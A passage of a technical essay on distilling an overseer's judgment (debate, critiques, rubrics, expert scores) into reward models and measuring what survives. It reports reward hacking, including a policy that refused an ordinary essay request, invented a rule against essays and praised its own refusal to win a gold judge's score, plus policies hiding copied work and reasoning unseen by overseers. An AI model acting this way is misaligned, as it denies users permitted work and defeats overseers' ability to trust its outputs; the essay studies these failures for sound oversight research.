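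| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 |

At the Opus prices, 5,000 labels would cost $3,800 without rebuttals and $7,750 with them. These estimates leave out the cost of producing the answers, which is part of a training run anyway. Rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, but the experiment didn't test this.

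A better judge can reduce the benefit of adding a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, macro-F1 from the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801. With the critic's opening included, macro-F1 was about 0.847 under either judge, so the critique's contribution shrank from 18.5 points to 4.6. A developer with a labeling budget should compare the cost of a better judge with the cost of a critic.

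### What the reward model sees when it scores

More accurate labels may not produce a more accurate reward model. The judge used a transcript to reach its verdict. If the reward model sees only the problem and the program, it has to predict that verdict without the objections in the transcript that led to it.

Christiano's 2016 essay *Semi-supervised learning from side information* considers a series of increasingly expensive labels. For the tree program, such a series might start with the judge's opinion of the answer alone, then include its verdicts after a critique and after a full debate, and end with an expert's review. The reward model should predict an expensive label, but it may have to score a new rollout without any of the cheaper labels or arguments that precede that label.

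Let *t* be the transcript. With unlimited data and a sufficiently capable model, cross-entropy training would lead to

*P*(accept | *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*t* | *x*, *y*) × *P*(accept | *x*, *y*, *t*)

where the sum covers every debate that the answer could have produced. The ideal prediction is the average verdict over those debates.

Suppose a program has a subtle flaw that critics find in 60% of debates. The judge accepts the program in 10% of the debates where the critic finds the flaw and 80% of those where it doesn't. The overall acceptance rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. A reward model that predicts 38% has averaged over whether the critic happened to find the flaw.

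But the reward model can only do this if it can recognize such programs. Suppose half of the programs it can't tell apart from this one are sound, and the judge accepts sound programs 95% of the time and unsound ones about 39% of the time. The reward model's best prediction for all of them is then about 67%, even though the debates separated the sound programs from the unsound ones.

One solution is to supply the missing information at scoring time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on people's verdicts about debates and consultancies. Their judge received transcripts during both training and scoring, so it did not lack that information. However, every new score requires new speeches.

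A single critique costs less than a debate, but the total can still be large. In Elasky and colleagues' figures, the critic's opening added about half a cent per label for the larger Qwen pair and 33 cents for the Opus pair. Over the 1,024,000 rollouts in the earlier example, that comes to about $5,000 for the Qwen pair and $338,000 for the Opus pair.

Information about a prompt takes less work per rollout than information about an answer because every rollout for that prompt can share it. A developer can write one reference answer and use it to score any number of rollouts. Debate objections usually concern one answer, so they can't be shared this way. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that grades each response from 1 to 10 against a reference, and cites earlier work in which judging without a reference gave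 a poor reward signal. However, many open-ended tasks have no single answer that could serve as the reference.

Another approach uses the extra information during training to teach the reward model to judge answers without it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. The reward model first writes an evaluation without seeing the reference rubric. It then recalculates the probability of each token it wrote, this time with the rubric in its input. If the rubric raises the probability of a token that names a criterion from 10% to 40%, training makes that token more likely even when the rubric is absent. Tokens that the rubric makes less likely get almost no weight. After training, the reward model writes its own criteria.

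The kind of extra information matters. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) studied a related method for training policies on mathematics, in which a teacher model with extra information assesses a student's reasoning. A reference answer barely changed the teacher's token probabilities where the student went wrong, while a critique changed them much more. If the same holds for reward models, an objection from a debate may be more useful in training than the correct answer, even though no objection will be available after training.

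### What to store as a label

The main label formats differ in how much of the overseer's work they preserve, and the reward model can't learn from information that developers discard at labeling time.

| Label | What it preserves | Cost beyond reaching the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Right or wrong, or which answer won | None |
| Probability | The verdict and the overseer's confidence | Little to collect, but someone must check that the confidence is reliable |
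| Critique | The flaws and strengths the overseer chose to mention | Writing time for a person; little for an AI judge that has already written its reasons |
| Marked rubric | The criteria and the result on each | Writing the criteria, then marking every answer against them |
| Full grading trace | All the written reasoning and the final score | Little for an AI judge; a lot for a person, plus longer training examples |

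Some pipelines deliberately collect scores without reasons. *RM-Distiller* (2026) prompts a language model to score two answers from 1 to 10 and forbids any explanation. This saves output tokens, but if the answers get 8 and 6, nobody can tell from the scores whether accuracy or level of detail made the difference.

Recording the judge's probabilities takes little extra work and improves the training data when they are accurate. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when they asked it to state a probability. They got better-calibrated figures by fine-tuning it and reading the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the winner. They then trained debaters with a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Two versions that used the judge's confidence beat a version that used only wins and losses in 67% and 71% of debates. But a judge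 like the one that was 99% sure of its invented line of code would give its errors a large weight in training.

Rubrics break one large judgment into smaller ones, which can make errors easier to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that models in pilot debates on mathematics reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who ran the pilots, favor rubric grading as the next test because a judge can check each item separately. Step labels divide the judgment further, marking every step of the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces noise by having several frontier models mark each criterion and keeping the median.

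A rubric can also be wrong. In *C2* (2026), the reward model must classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it.

Once a language model has written programs to do the grading, another million labels cost almost nothing. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) used 80 small programs written this way to label 20,000 pairs of answers. Reward models trained on these labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, than those trained on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs. The method only works for judgments that a program can express, which are unlikely to include the hard cases that justify a debate or expert review.

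Critiques and full traces preserve the most information from the expensive verdict, but a reward model that outputs only a number can't be trained on them directly. Full traces also don't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed.

### Reward models that write out their reasons

Generative reward models can train on written reasons, and they can write their own objection when no critic is available. Each score takes more compute, however, because the model may have to generate hundreds of tokens instead of making a single pass, which reduces the saving from amortization.

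The design spread quickly between 2024 and 2026. Li and colleagues cite GenRM (2024), DeepSeek-GRM (2025) and RM-R1 as models that reason before they choose between answers. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) credits DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) with adding "meta-verification", a check on the verifier's own assessments, to make them more faithful. It also points out that many generative verifiers still end with a yes or no, which provides little signal for reinforcement learning when several rollouts get the same verdict.

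Reward models that output only a number can still outscore those that write out their reasons. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the best single-number model scored 93.8% on RewardBench, against 87.2% for their own generative model. But on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style, the generative model scored 75.7% and the single-number model 67.3%. The generative model was also smaller, with 8 billion parameters against 27 billion.

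A reward model's written reasons may have little to do with its verdict. A model choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, and training that checks only the choice rewards whatever critique accompanies a correct one. The model can learn to pick a winner from length or style and then write reasons to fit.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect. They trained a model first on a larger model's structured evaluations, then on verdicts alone. The second stage raised the accuracy of the model's final choices from 72.8% to 74.9%, but it lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3% and also lowered a measure of how consistent the evaluations were.

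To prevent this, they trained a second model to compare answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the final choice. The reward model was then rewarded for agreeing with it on each criterion. Combined with the training-only rubrics, this raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8% and final accuracy to 76.7%. The second model is also a learned judge, so its mistakes can spread to the reward model, but the evaluation used references based on human feedback, not the second model's verdicts.

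Li and colleagues extended a limited supply of human critiques to a larger set of bare verdicts. They had critiques for 12,000 pairs of answers and only preferences for another 48,000. From the critiques, they trained a helper model to list the key points that a good evaluation should cover and to mark each one as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's quality score is

*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

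where *m*, *u* and *e* count the matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. An incorrect point costs more than a missing one, which discourages the model from padding its critique with guesses. The reward model earns this credit only when its final choice is also correct, so it can't profit from a good critique that ends in the wrong verdict.

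On the larger of the two base models, training with critiques raised the reward model's average over seven benchmarks to 70.3, compared with 67.4 for training on bare verdicts. After 100 steps of training with the bare-verdict reward model, a policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, rose from 15.2 to 19.2, but its score for following explicit instructions fell from 84.8 to 83.7. With the critique-trained reward model, the two scores rose to 21.4 and 87.1. The human critiques came from a general dataset of assistant responses, so it is unclear whether objections from debates or reviews by specialists would help as much.

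## Measuring how much of the overseer's judgment survives

Developers need to know how much of the overseer's judgment a trained reward model has kept. They can compare its evaluations with the overseer's on outputs held out from training. They can also use the reward model to train a policy and measure how much the policy improves.

| Measure | What it compares | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The reward model's verdicts with the overseer's | It doesn't show which is right when they differ |
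| Accuracy | The reward model's verdicts with the correct answers | Tasks that need expensive oversight often have no answer key |
| Advantage correlation | The two sets of scores, each relative to other rollouts for the same prompt | It describes only the policy's current outputs |
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | The result with a baseline and the best achievable result | For a policy, developers learn it only after paying for a training run |

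### One agreement rate, three outcomes

Suppose a cheap judge evaluates 70% of answers correctly, and a judge who reads a debate evaluates 85% correctly. A developer trains a reward model on the debate judge's verdicts, and it agrees with that judge on 90% of held-out answers. The reward model's accuracy could still be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

Each verdict is either right or wrong, so when the reward model and the overseer disagree, exactly one of them is right. The reward model gains on the overseer when they disagree about an answer that the overseer misjudged, and loses ground when the overseer was right. If *q* is the share of disagreements that fall on the overseer's mistakes, the reward model's accuracy is

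0.85 + 0.10 × (2*q* − 1)

If disagreements fall at random, *q* is 0.15, because the overseer is wrong 15% of the time. The last column below shows the reward model's lead over the cheap judge divided by the overseer's 15-point lead.

| Where the disagreements fall | *q* | Reward model's accuracy | Share of the overseer's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.15 | 78% | 53% |
| Only where the overseer was right | 0 | 75% | 33% |
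| Only where the overseer was wrong | 1 | 95% | 167% |

Agreement alone therefore doesn't show how much of the overseer's judgment has survived. The 33% case is a realistic worry, since a reward model that never sees the debate will probably miss many of the flaws the debate exposed.

A developer can measure the difference in accuracy between the reward model and the overseer without checking every answer. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference. If they agree on 90% of 1,000 held-out answers, a more careful reviewer has to judge only the other 100. If the reviewer sides with the reward model on 15 of those and with the overseer on 85, the reward model is seven percentage points less accurate than the overseer.

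Agreement also needs a baseline, since two judges who are usually right will often agree even if neither learned from the other. The cheap judge in the example would match the overseer on 64% of answers if their mistakes were independent. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, with three unrelated models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% of cases, while the 55% model can agree with it on at most 60%. To measure copying, they trained a second student on a different teacher and checked whether the first student matched the first teacher better than the second student did.

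A student model can be more accurate than its teacher only if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. When Stanton and colleagues trained an image classifier to imitate another of the same design, more training data made the student agree with the teacher more but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The students usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

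Later results on distillation are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong link between agreement with the teacher and improvement on small datasets, while *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak link between agreement and performance. How much copying helps probably depends on how much better the teacher is than the student would be on its own. A careful overseer should be much better than a reward model trained without its judgments, so more agreement will usually help, but it is still worth checking where they disagree.

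### What a recovered gap means

The last column of the table is a form of PGR:

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's accuracy as the floor and the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would therefore have a PGR of zero. In the debate example, the floor is the cheap judge's accuracy and the ceiling is the overseer's, so a perfect copy of the overseer would have a PGR of 100%.

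PGR figures are comparable only if their floors and ceilings are. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a policy trained on a single AI judge's verdicts reached 72.6% accuracy in mathematics, and one trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. Adding a critic raised the judge-trained policy's accuracy to 74.7%, so debate recovered 2.1 points, or about 45% of the gap. Ye and Benton instead measured the gap between an untrained policy and one trained directly on the expert's scores. On short stories that gap was 39 points out of 100, so recovering 45% of it would mean a gain of almost 18 points.

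The ceiling can also depend on the researchers' judgment. Ye and Benton's direct training eventually caused mode collapse, in which a policy keeps producing similar outputs, and they chose by hand where to stop. Stopping later, at a higher score, would have lowered every PGR they reported.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to training

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks, using a range of AI judges to mark answers against rubrics. They used F1 to measure each judge's agreement with three frontier models. Agreement helped identify the weakest judges, which could harm training, but it did not reliably identify the best one. On one set of medical questions, a policy scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, even though GPT oss 20B had the higher agreement.

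This is partly because agreement counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them by points. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria worth one point each and one worth ten. A judge that gets only the ten-point criterion wrong has marked 90% of the criteria correctly, but it can still score a bad answer above a good one.

Training also needs scores that separate the rollouts for the same prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the reference verdicts less often in all four settings, yet they produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they gave fewer ties. If six of eight rollouts receive 0.8, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy gets no information about which rollout in each tied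 pair is better.

Even genuine errors in a reward model differ in their effects, and some can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the push toward an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a mediocre answer has probability 0.50 and reward 0.6, the best answer has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and all other answers have reward zero. The average reward is 0.31, so the push is 0.145 toward the mediocre answer and about 0.007 toward the best one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero, the policy moves away from it and the push toward the best answer rises to about 0.010.

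That helpful error lowers ranking accuracy. Shang and colleagues designed versions of the measure that weight errors by the harm they do. These versions usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Comparing scores within a prompt

The correlation between two sets of scores across all prompts can also mislead, because some prompts are easier than others. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. They were better at identifying prompts with good answers than at identifying the best answer to a given prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have.

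A policy update depends on the same differences within a prompt. The relevant quantity is a rollout's advantage, which is its score minus the average score for that prompt. (Some algorithms also divide by the spread of the scores.) Advantage correlation compares the overseer's advantages, *A*ₒ, with the reward model's, *A*ₘ. It finds the correlation separately for each prompt, then averages:

*ρ* = Eₓ[ E*ᵧ*[*A*ₒ*A*ₘ | *x*] / (*σ*ₒ*σ*ₘ) ]

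Here E means an average, *x* is a prompt, *y* is a rollout, and *σ*ₒ and *σ*ₘ are the standard deviations of the two sets of advantages for that prompt.

### Predicting the effect of an update

Ye and Benton show why this correlation should matter. Let *π*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the policy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *R*(*x*, *y*) be the overseer's score for that answer. The policy's average score from the overseer is

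*J* = Eₓ[ Σ *π*(*y* | *x*) *R*(*x*, *y*) ]

where the sum covers all possible answers.

1. An update changes the probabilities but not the overseer's scores, so Δ*J* = Eₓ[ Σ Δ*π*(*y* | *x*) *R*(*x*, *y*) ].
2. Assume that the update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and the reward model's advantage: Δ*π*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *η* *π*(*y* | *x*) *A*ₘ(*x*, *y*), where *η* is a small step size.
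3. Substituting this into the first equation gives Δ*J* ≈ *η* E[*R* × *A*ₘ], with the average taken over the policy's own rollouts. The expected change in the overseer's score is proportional to the average product of the overseer's score and the reward model's advantage.
4. The reward model's advantages average to zero within each prompt, so subtracting the overseer's average score for that prompt changes nothing. The result is Δ*J* ≈ *η* E[*A*ₒ × *A*ₘ].

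For example, suppose a prompt has four equally likely answers. The overseer scores them 80, 60, 50 and 50, and the reward model scores them 9, 7, 8 and 4. The overseer's advantages are 20, 0, −10 and −10, and the reward model's are 2, 0, 1 and −3. The products of the paired advantages average 15, so a step size of 0.01 should raise the overseer's average score by 0.15 points. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is 0.65, even though the reward model ranks the third answer above the second.

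The predicted gain depends on both the correlation and how much the rollouts differ in the overseer's judgment. If the overseer considers all the rollouts almost equally good, even a perfect reward model can't improve the policy much.

The derivation assumes that the update is small and that each answer's probability moves independently. In a real policy, all answers depend on the same weights, so making one more likely also affects others. Ye and Benton give another version that uses the actual change in the weights:

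Δ*J* ≈ ∇*J*(*θ*)ᵀΔ*θ*

*θ* is the weights, and ∇*J* is the direction that would raise the overseer's average score fastest. This version doesn't need the assumption about independent answers, but it still assumes a small update and needs overseer scores to estimate ∇*J*.

### The cost and limits of the prediction

Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert-scored samples to measure the correlation cleanly. That is a fifth of the 5,000-label budget in the earlier example, and it takes 500 hours of expert time at 30 minutes per label. Smaller samples make it hard to choose between similar reward models. If the true correlation is 0.4, the standard error is about 0.08 with 100 independent samples and 0.03 with 1,000. In Ye and Benton's short-story experiments, switching between versions of the grading instructions changed the correlation by around 0.1. Rollouts for the same prompt aren't fully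 independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Noise in the overseer's scores also limits the correlation. When Ye and Benton's short-story expert graded the same work repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points. If the rollouts' true quality had a standard deviation of five points, a reward model that predicted the expert's average score perfectly would correlate with individual scores at only about 0.74.

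Among reward models built in similar ways, higher correlations tended to lead to better training. But a positive correlation did not guarantee improvement. In later rounds of the short-story experiments, the correlation with a rubric-based reward model was sometimes positive while the expert's scores for the policy's stories fell. Both versions of the prediction tended to overestimate improvement, and they mostly predicted gains even when scores fell. In one case the weight-based version did predict a decline, but the actual decline was much larger.

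Ye and Benton suggest this is because scores can collapse much faster than they improve, for instance when a policy becomes incoherent or writes far too much. Such failures are also hard to anticipate from a sample. A problem that affects one rollout in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among 1,000, so it usually doesn't affect the measured correlation. If the reward model scores such rollouts highly, training can make the problem common.

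The prediction also covers only the next small step. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods that sample several answers and use a reward model to choose one. They proved that, for a broad class of these methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout as selection becomes stronger or changes direction exactly once. An early gain can therefore be followed by a decline. The proof doesn't cover policies whose weights change during training, but over-optimization often follows the same pattern there.

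### Why agreement falls during training

A fixed reward model can become less reliable as the policy trains against it, because training favors answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Suppose the reward model agrees with the overseer on 95% of ordinary answers but only 30% of answers with fake citations. If 2% of the policy's answers have fake citations, overall agreement is about 94%. If the reward model scores these answers highly and training raises their share to 40%, agreement drops to 69%.

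*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a policy exploited its reward by making cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do this, so a reward that matched good driving on ordinary traffic could still fail badly once the policy learned to stop cars this way.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks this decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance:

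MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 88 of those and eight of the ten wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is only 0.27 because it rejects just two of the ten wrong answers. Accuracy is especially misleading during training, since a judge that accepts almost everything will seem to improve whenever the policy does.

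The judge in that experiment never changed. Without a critic, its MCC fell steadily as the policy trained, while the policy's reward rose and its accuracy eventually declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Ye and Benton also saw advantage correlation fall during training, and it tended to fall faster for reward models that were easier to exploit. Reward models from successive rounds of their process had similar correlations on outputs close to the original policy's, but after several hundred updates those from later rounds matched the expert more closely. Checking the correlation only at the start would have missed this difference.

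Errors on rare outputs may not matter in a short training run. Shang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, such errors have little effect if the starting policy is unlikely enough to produce those outputs. But for the guarantee to hold, that probability must shrink exponentially with the length of training.

### Using a strong model as the overseer

Tracking these changes requires fresh verdicts throughout training, which is rarely practical with human experts. Many experiments therefore use a strong AI model as a "gold" overseer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b label about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, then score policies trained with those judges on 1,000 test prompts. A human expert spending 30 minutes on each example would have needed 82,000 hours for the labels alone.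 Because the same model labeled the examples and scored the policies, a fall in its scores also can't be due to a change of overseer.

This makes it possible to study over-optimization, but it also counts the gold model's mistakes as correct. To reduce this problem, Plesner and colleagues compared their results with each of three frontier models from different companies and averaged the resulting measures, though models can share biases. They also had two people check 50 of one model's verdicts, and neither found an error. That is reassuring, but even a model that was wrong 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of passing such a check.

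A single gold model is also simpler than a group of human experts, who may disagree about what makes a story or research plan good. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their AI expert simplifies real experts' preferences. Their research-plan experiment used Claude models as both the expert and the reward model, and a reward model may imitate a related model more easily than it would a person.

The most serious problem is that a policy can learn to fool the gold model too. Liu and colleagues found that judges with nearly equal agreement could produce very different policies, and that the apparently successful policies used a trick to score highly with the gold model. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, for example, one policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It did the same in all 100 examples the researchers inspected.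 They rewrote the gold model's instructions to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

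## Whether a reward model can match an overseer more capable than itself

A reward model usually gets much less computation per verdict than the overseer it imitates, so it may be unable to reproduce some verdicts however many labels it trains on. Whether this happens depends on why the overseer is better. The overseer may spend longer reasoning, have more knowledge, or have evidence that the reward model never receives.

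| The overseer's advantage | Example | What training on its verdicts can do |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | A judge works through a proof line by line | Often a lot, unless the check needs many steps in sequence |
| More knowledge | A chemist knows that two reagents react violently | Bring out what the reward model already knows, and add a little |
| Unseen evidence | A reviewer looks up a cited paper | Teach how such cases usually turn out, but not what the paper says |

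### More computation per verdict

A reward model might match a more capable overseer because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one of the 100 was right 91.9% of the time. A weighted combination of 33 reward models and AI judges picked a right answer 87.7% of the time, though the largest of them was about the same size as the model that wrote the answers.

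Training can also store the results of long deliberation. The same project trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict the combination's scores. On graduate-level science questions, it kept 98.2% of the combination's performance and cut the computation by at least 97%. The small model was a text encoder, which can score an answer but isn't built to write one.

The small model probably did so well because it only had to score one model's answers to one set of questions, and it trained on 80% of the data and was tested on the rest. A reward model has a similar advantage, since it needs to judge only what its policy writes. But this experiment used the scores to pick among answers from a fixed model. Training a policy on those scores would have changed the answers, perhaps into ones the small model couldn't judge.

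Some checks are hard to distill into a reward model. Suppose a policy writes a program that rearranges five items thousands of times, using a different rule each time, and predicts their final order. An overseer can check the prediction by running the program or tracing every step. A reward model that outputs a single number has to judge the prediction in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can process many parts of the program at once, but a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers.

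He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that this limits accuracy on such problems regardless of how the model was trained. They use the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. When a long enough list of these rearrangements is applied in sequence, a model that makes a fixed number of passes can do no better than guess the final order, with a 1 in 60 chance of being right. Checking a claimed order doesn't avoid the problem, because a one-pass checker that never made mistakes could find the right order by testing all 60 in parallel.

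The researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each step solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models trained without writing down results did well only on short lists, although adding layers let them handle longer ones.

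The proof describes what happens as lists grow, so it doesn't show that a large reward model would fail at any particular length. A deep network can combine neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about eight rounds for 200 rearrangements. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) also notes that the known limits on shallow computation depend on widely believed conjectures.

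Memorizing the results would not help much. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) gives the example of checking a move late in a chess game, which requires knowing the board position after all the earlier moves. A model that relied on memory would have to store the position for every sequence of moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game.

A reward model can check an answer more easily when the policy shows its work. If the policy lists the order of the five items after every rearrangement, the reward model can check all the steps in parallel, because each depends only on the line before it. He and colleagues prove a related result for reasoning models, that a single pass is enough to read off the answer once a model has written out its reasoning. Developers can therefore make a reward model that uses little compute more useful by requiring the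 policy to show its intermediate steps.

A generative reward model can write the steps itself, but each score then takes more computation. Without written steps, models can become much less accurate at solving problems. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school mathematics problems with written steps, but 5.2% after training to answer without them. Judging a finished answer may need less reasoning than solving the problem, so a reward model could lose less accuracy without written steps.

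### Errors on the hard cases

High overall accuracy can hide a failure on the answers that justified an expensive overseer. Suppose 90% of answers are easy to judge and 10% are hard:

| Judge | Accuracy on easy answers | Accuracy on hard answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge | 98% | 50% | 93.2% |
| Reward model | 98% | 55% | 93.7% |
| Overseer | 98% | 90% | 97.2% |

The reward model is within 3.5 points of the overseer overall, but it keeps only an eighth of the improvement on hard answers. This pattern is to be expected because hard answers are more likely to need long checks or unusual knowledge, and only about 500 of 5,000 randomly chosen labels would cover them. A developer can check for this by measuring agreement separately on answers where the cheap judge and the overseer disagreed.

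### More knowledge

Extra thinking doesn't always make up for missing knowledge. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They interrupted failed attempts at mathematics and science problems and added one of three things: a prompt to double-check, a relevant hint from a stronger model, or a hint meant for a different problem. The hints did not reveal the answer.

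The researchers focused on points from which none of a model's sampled continuations had reached the right answer. Prompts to double-check helped a little at these points, and relevant hints helped much more. Unrelated hints did almost nothing, so the benefit didn't come just from adding text. Such points were more common in science than in mathematics. Smaller models also benefited less from the hints, so giving a small reward model the overseer's notes may not be enough for it to match the overseer.

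An overseer's verdicts can teach a reward model new facts, but only slowly. A set of 5,000 right-or-wrong verdicts contains at most 5,000 bits, the same as 625 characters of plain text. Written reasons contain far more. Verdicts are better at teaching the model which of its existing knowledge to use. If the model already encodes the fact that two reagents react violently, a few rejected lab plans might teach it to check for such reactions. Without that knowledge, it can learn only about the combinations that appear in the labelled plans.

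A reward model could also learn to send questions to stronger models when it is stuck, though each score would then cost more. Lee and colleagues trained a problem-solving model with 4 billion parameters to do this. The stronger models received only its questions, not the original problems. The share of hard problems that the small model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 41.6% and cost 2.7 times as much to run.

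### Evidence the reward model never sees

A reward model often lacks the debate transcript that an overseer can use, but a capable enough model could come up with the same objections by studying the answer. It could also work out the result of running a program. It can't work out facts that depend on evidence from outside the answer. If a reviewer calls a laboratory and learns that an experiment never took place, the reward model can't discover this by thinking about the report. At best, it can learn how often similar reports turn out to be false.

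The overseer can lack evidence too. In Christiano's example, an AI is asked for an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. The AI needed to look at only one picture, but the overseer might have to compare the result with every existing picture to notice the copying. This is the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer smarter than the policy can still know less about a particular output because it didn't see how the policy produced it.

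Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal version. An overseer B gives an action *y* the score *B*(*y*), while *U*(*y*) is the action's true value to B. Rewarding an agent A with *B*(*y*) works well if A can't predict B's mistakes. One way to write this is

E[*U*(*y*) − *B*(*y*) | *I*] = 0

where *I* is everything A knows, including how it chose *y*. The copied picture breaks this condition because A knows that it copied the picture, and can predict that B will overrate it.

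Sometimes the policy can supply the missing evidence. In an example from Arbital, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle. The overseer may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the agent's numbers are also part of a valid solution, but the agent can prove it by filling in the rest. If the overseer instead wants cat pictures without hidden messages, it may be possible to show that a picture contains a message, but there is no short way to show that it doesn't.

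Christiano's main remedy is to let the overseer see how the policy reached its output. This is easy if the policy looked up a painting, since the overseer can look at the same one. It is much harder if the policy memorized the painting during training and reproduced it from its weights. Developers could also train the policy to point out similarities between its work and existing pictures. But a policy that reveals copying may get a lower score, so training it to make good pictures can conflict with training it to explain them.

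Reading a policy's written reasoning helps only if it includes the important reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that if models can reason extensively without writing their reasoning down, developers will find it harder to understand the models' motives and catch dangerous plans. An overseer could reject everything it doesn't understand, but it would then also reject good work whose benefits are hard to explain.

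If an overseer never penalizes copied paintings because it doesn't recognize them, a reward model trained on its verdicts won't learn to penalize them either. If the reward model starts from the same weights as the policy, it may have memorized the same paintings and be able to recognize a copy, but the verdicts won't teach it to use that ability.

### Imitating a more capable overseer

Even a well-informed overseer may work in a way that a weaker model can't copy. In another of Christiano's examples, a person stacks blocks quickly, and 99% of the towers stay up. An AI that stacks at the same speed knocks its tower over every time. It would do better to go slowly, but an AI trained to imitate the person will probably stack quickly and fail, because the person does that 1% of the time and never stacks slowly.

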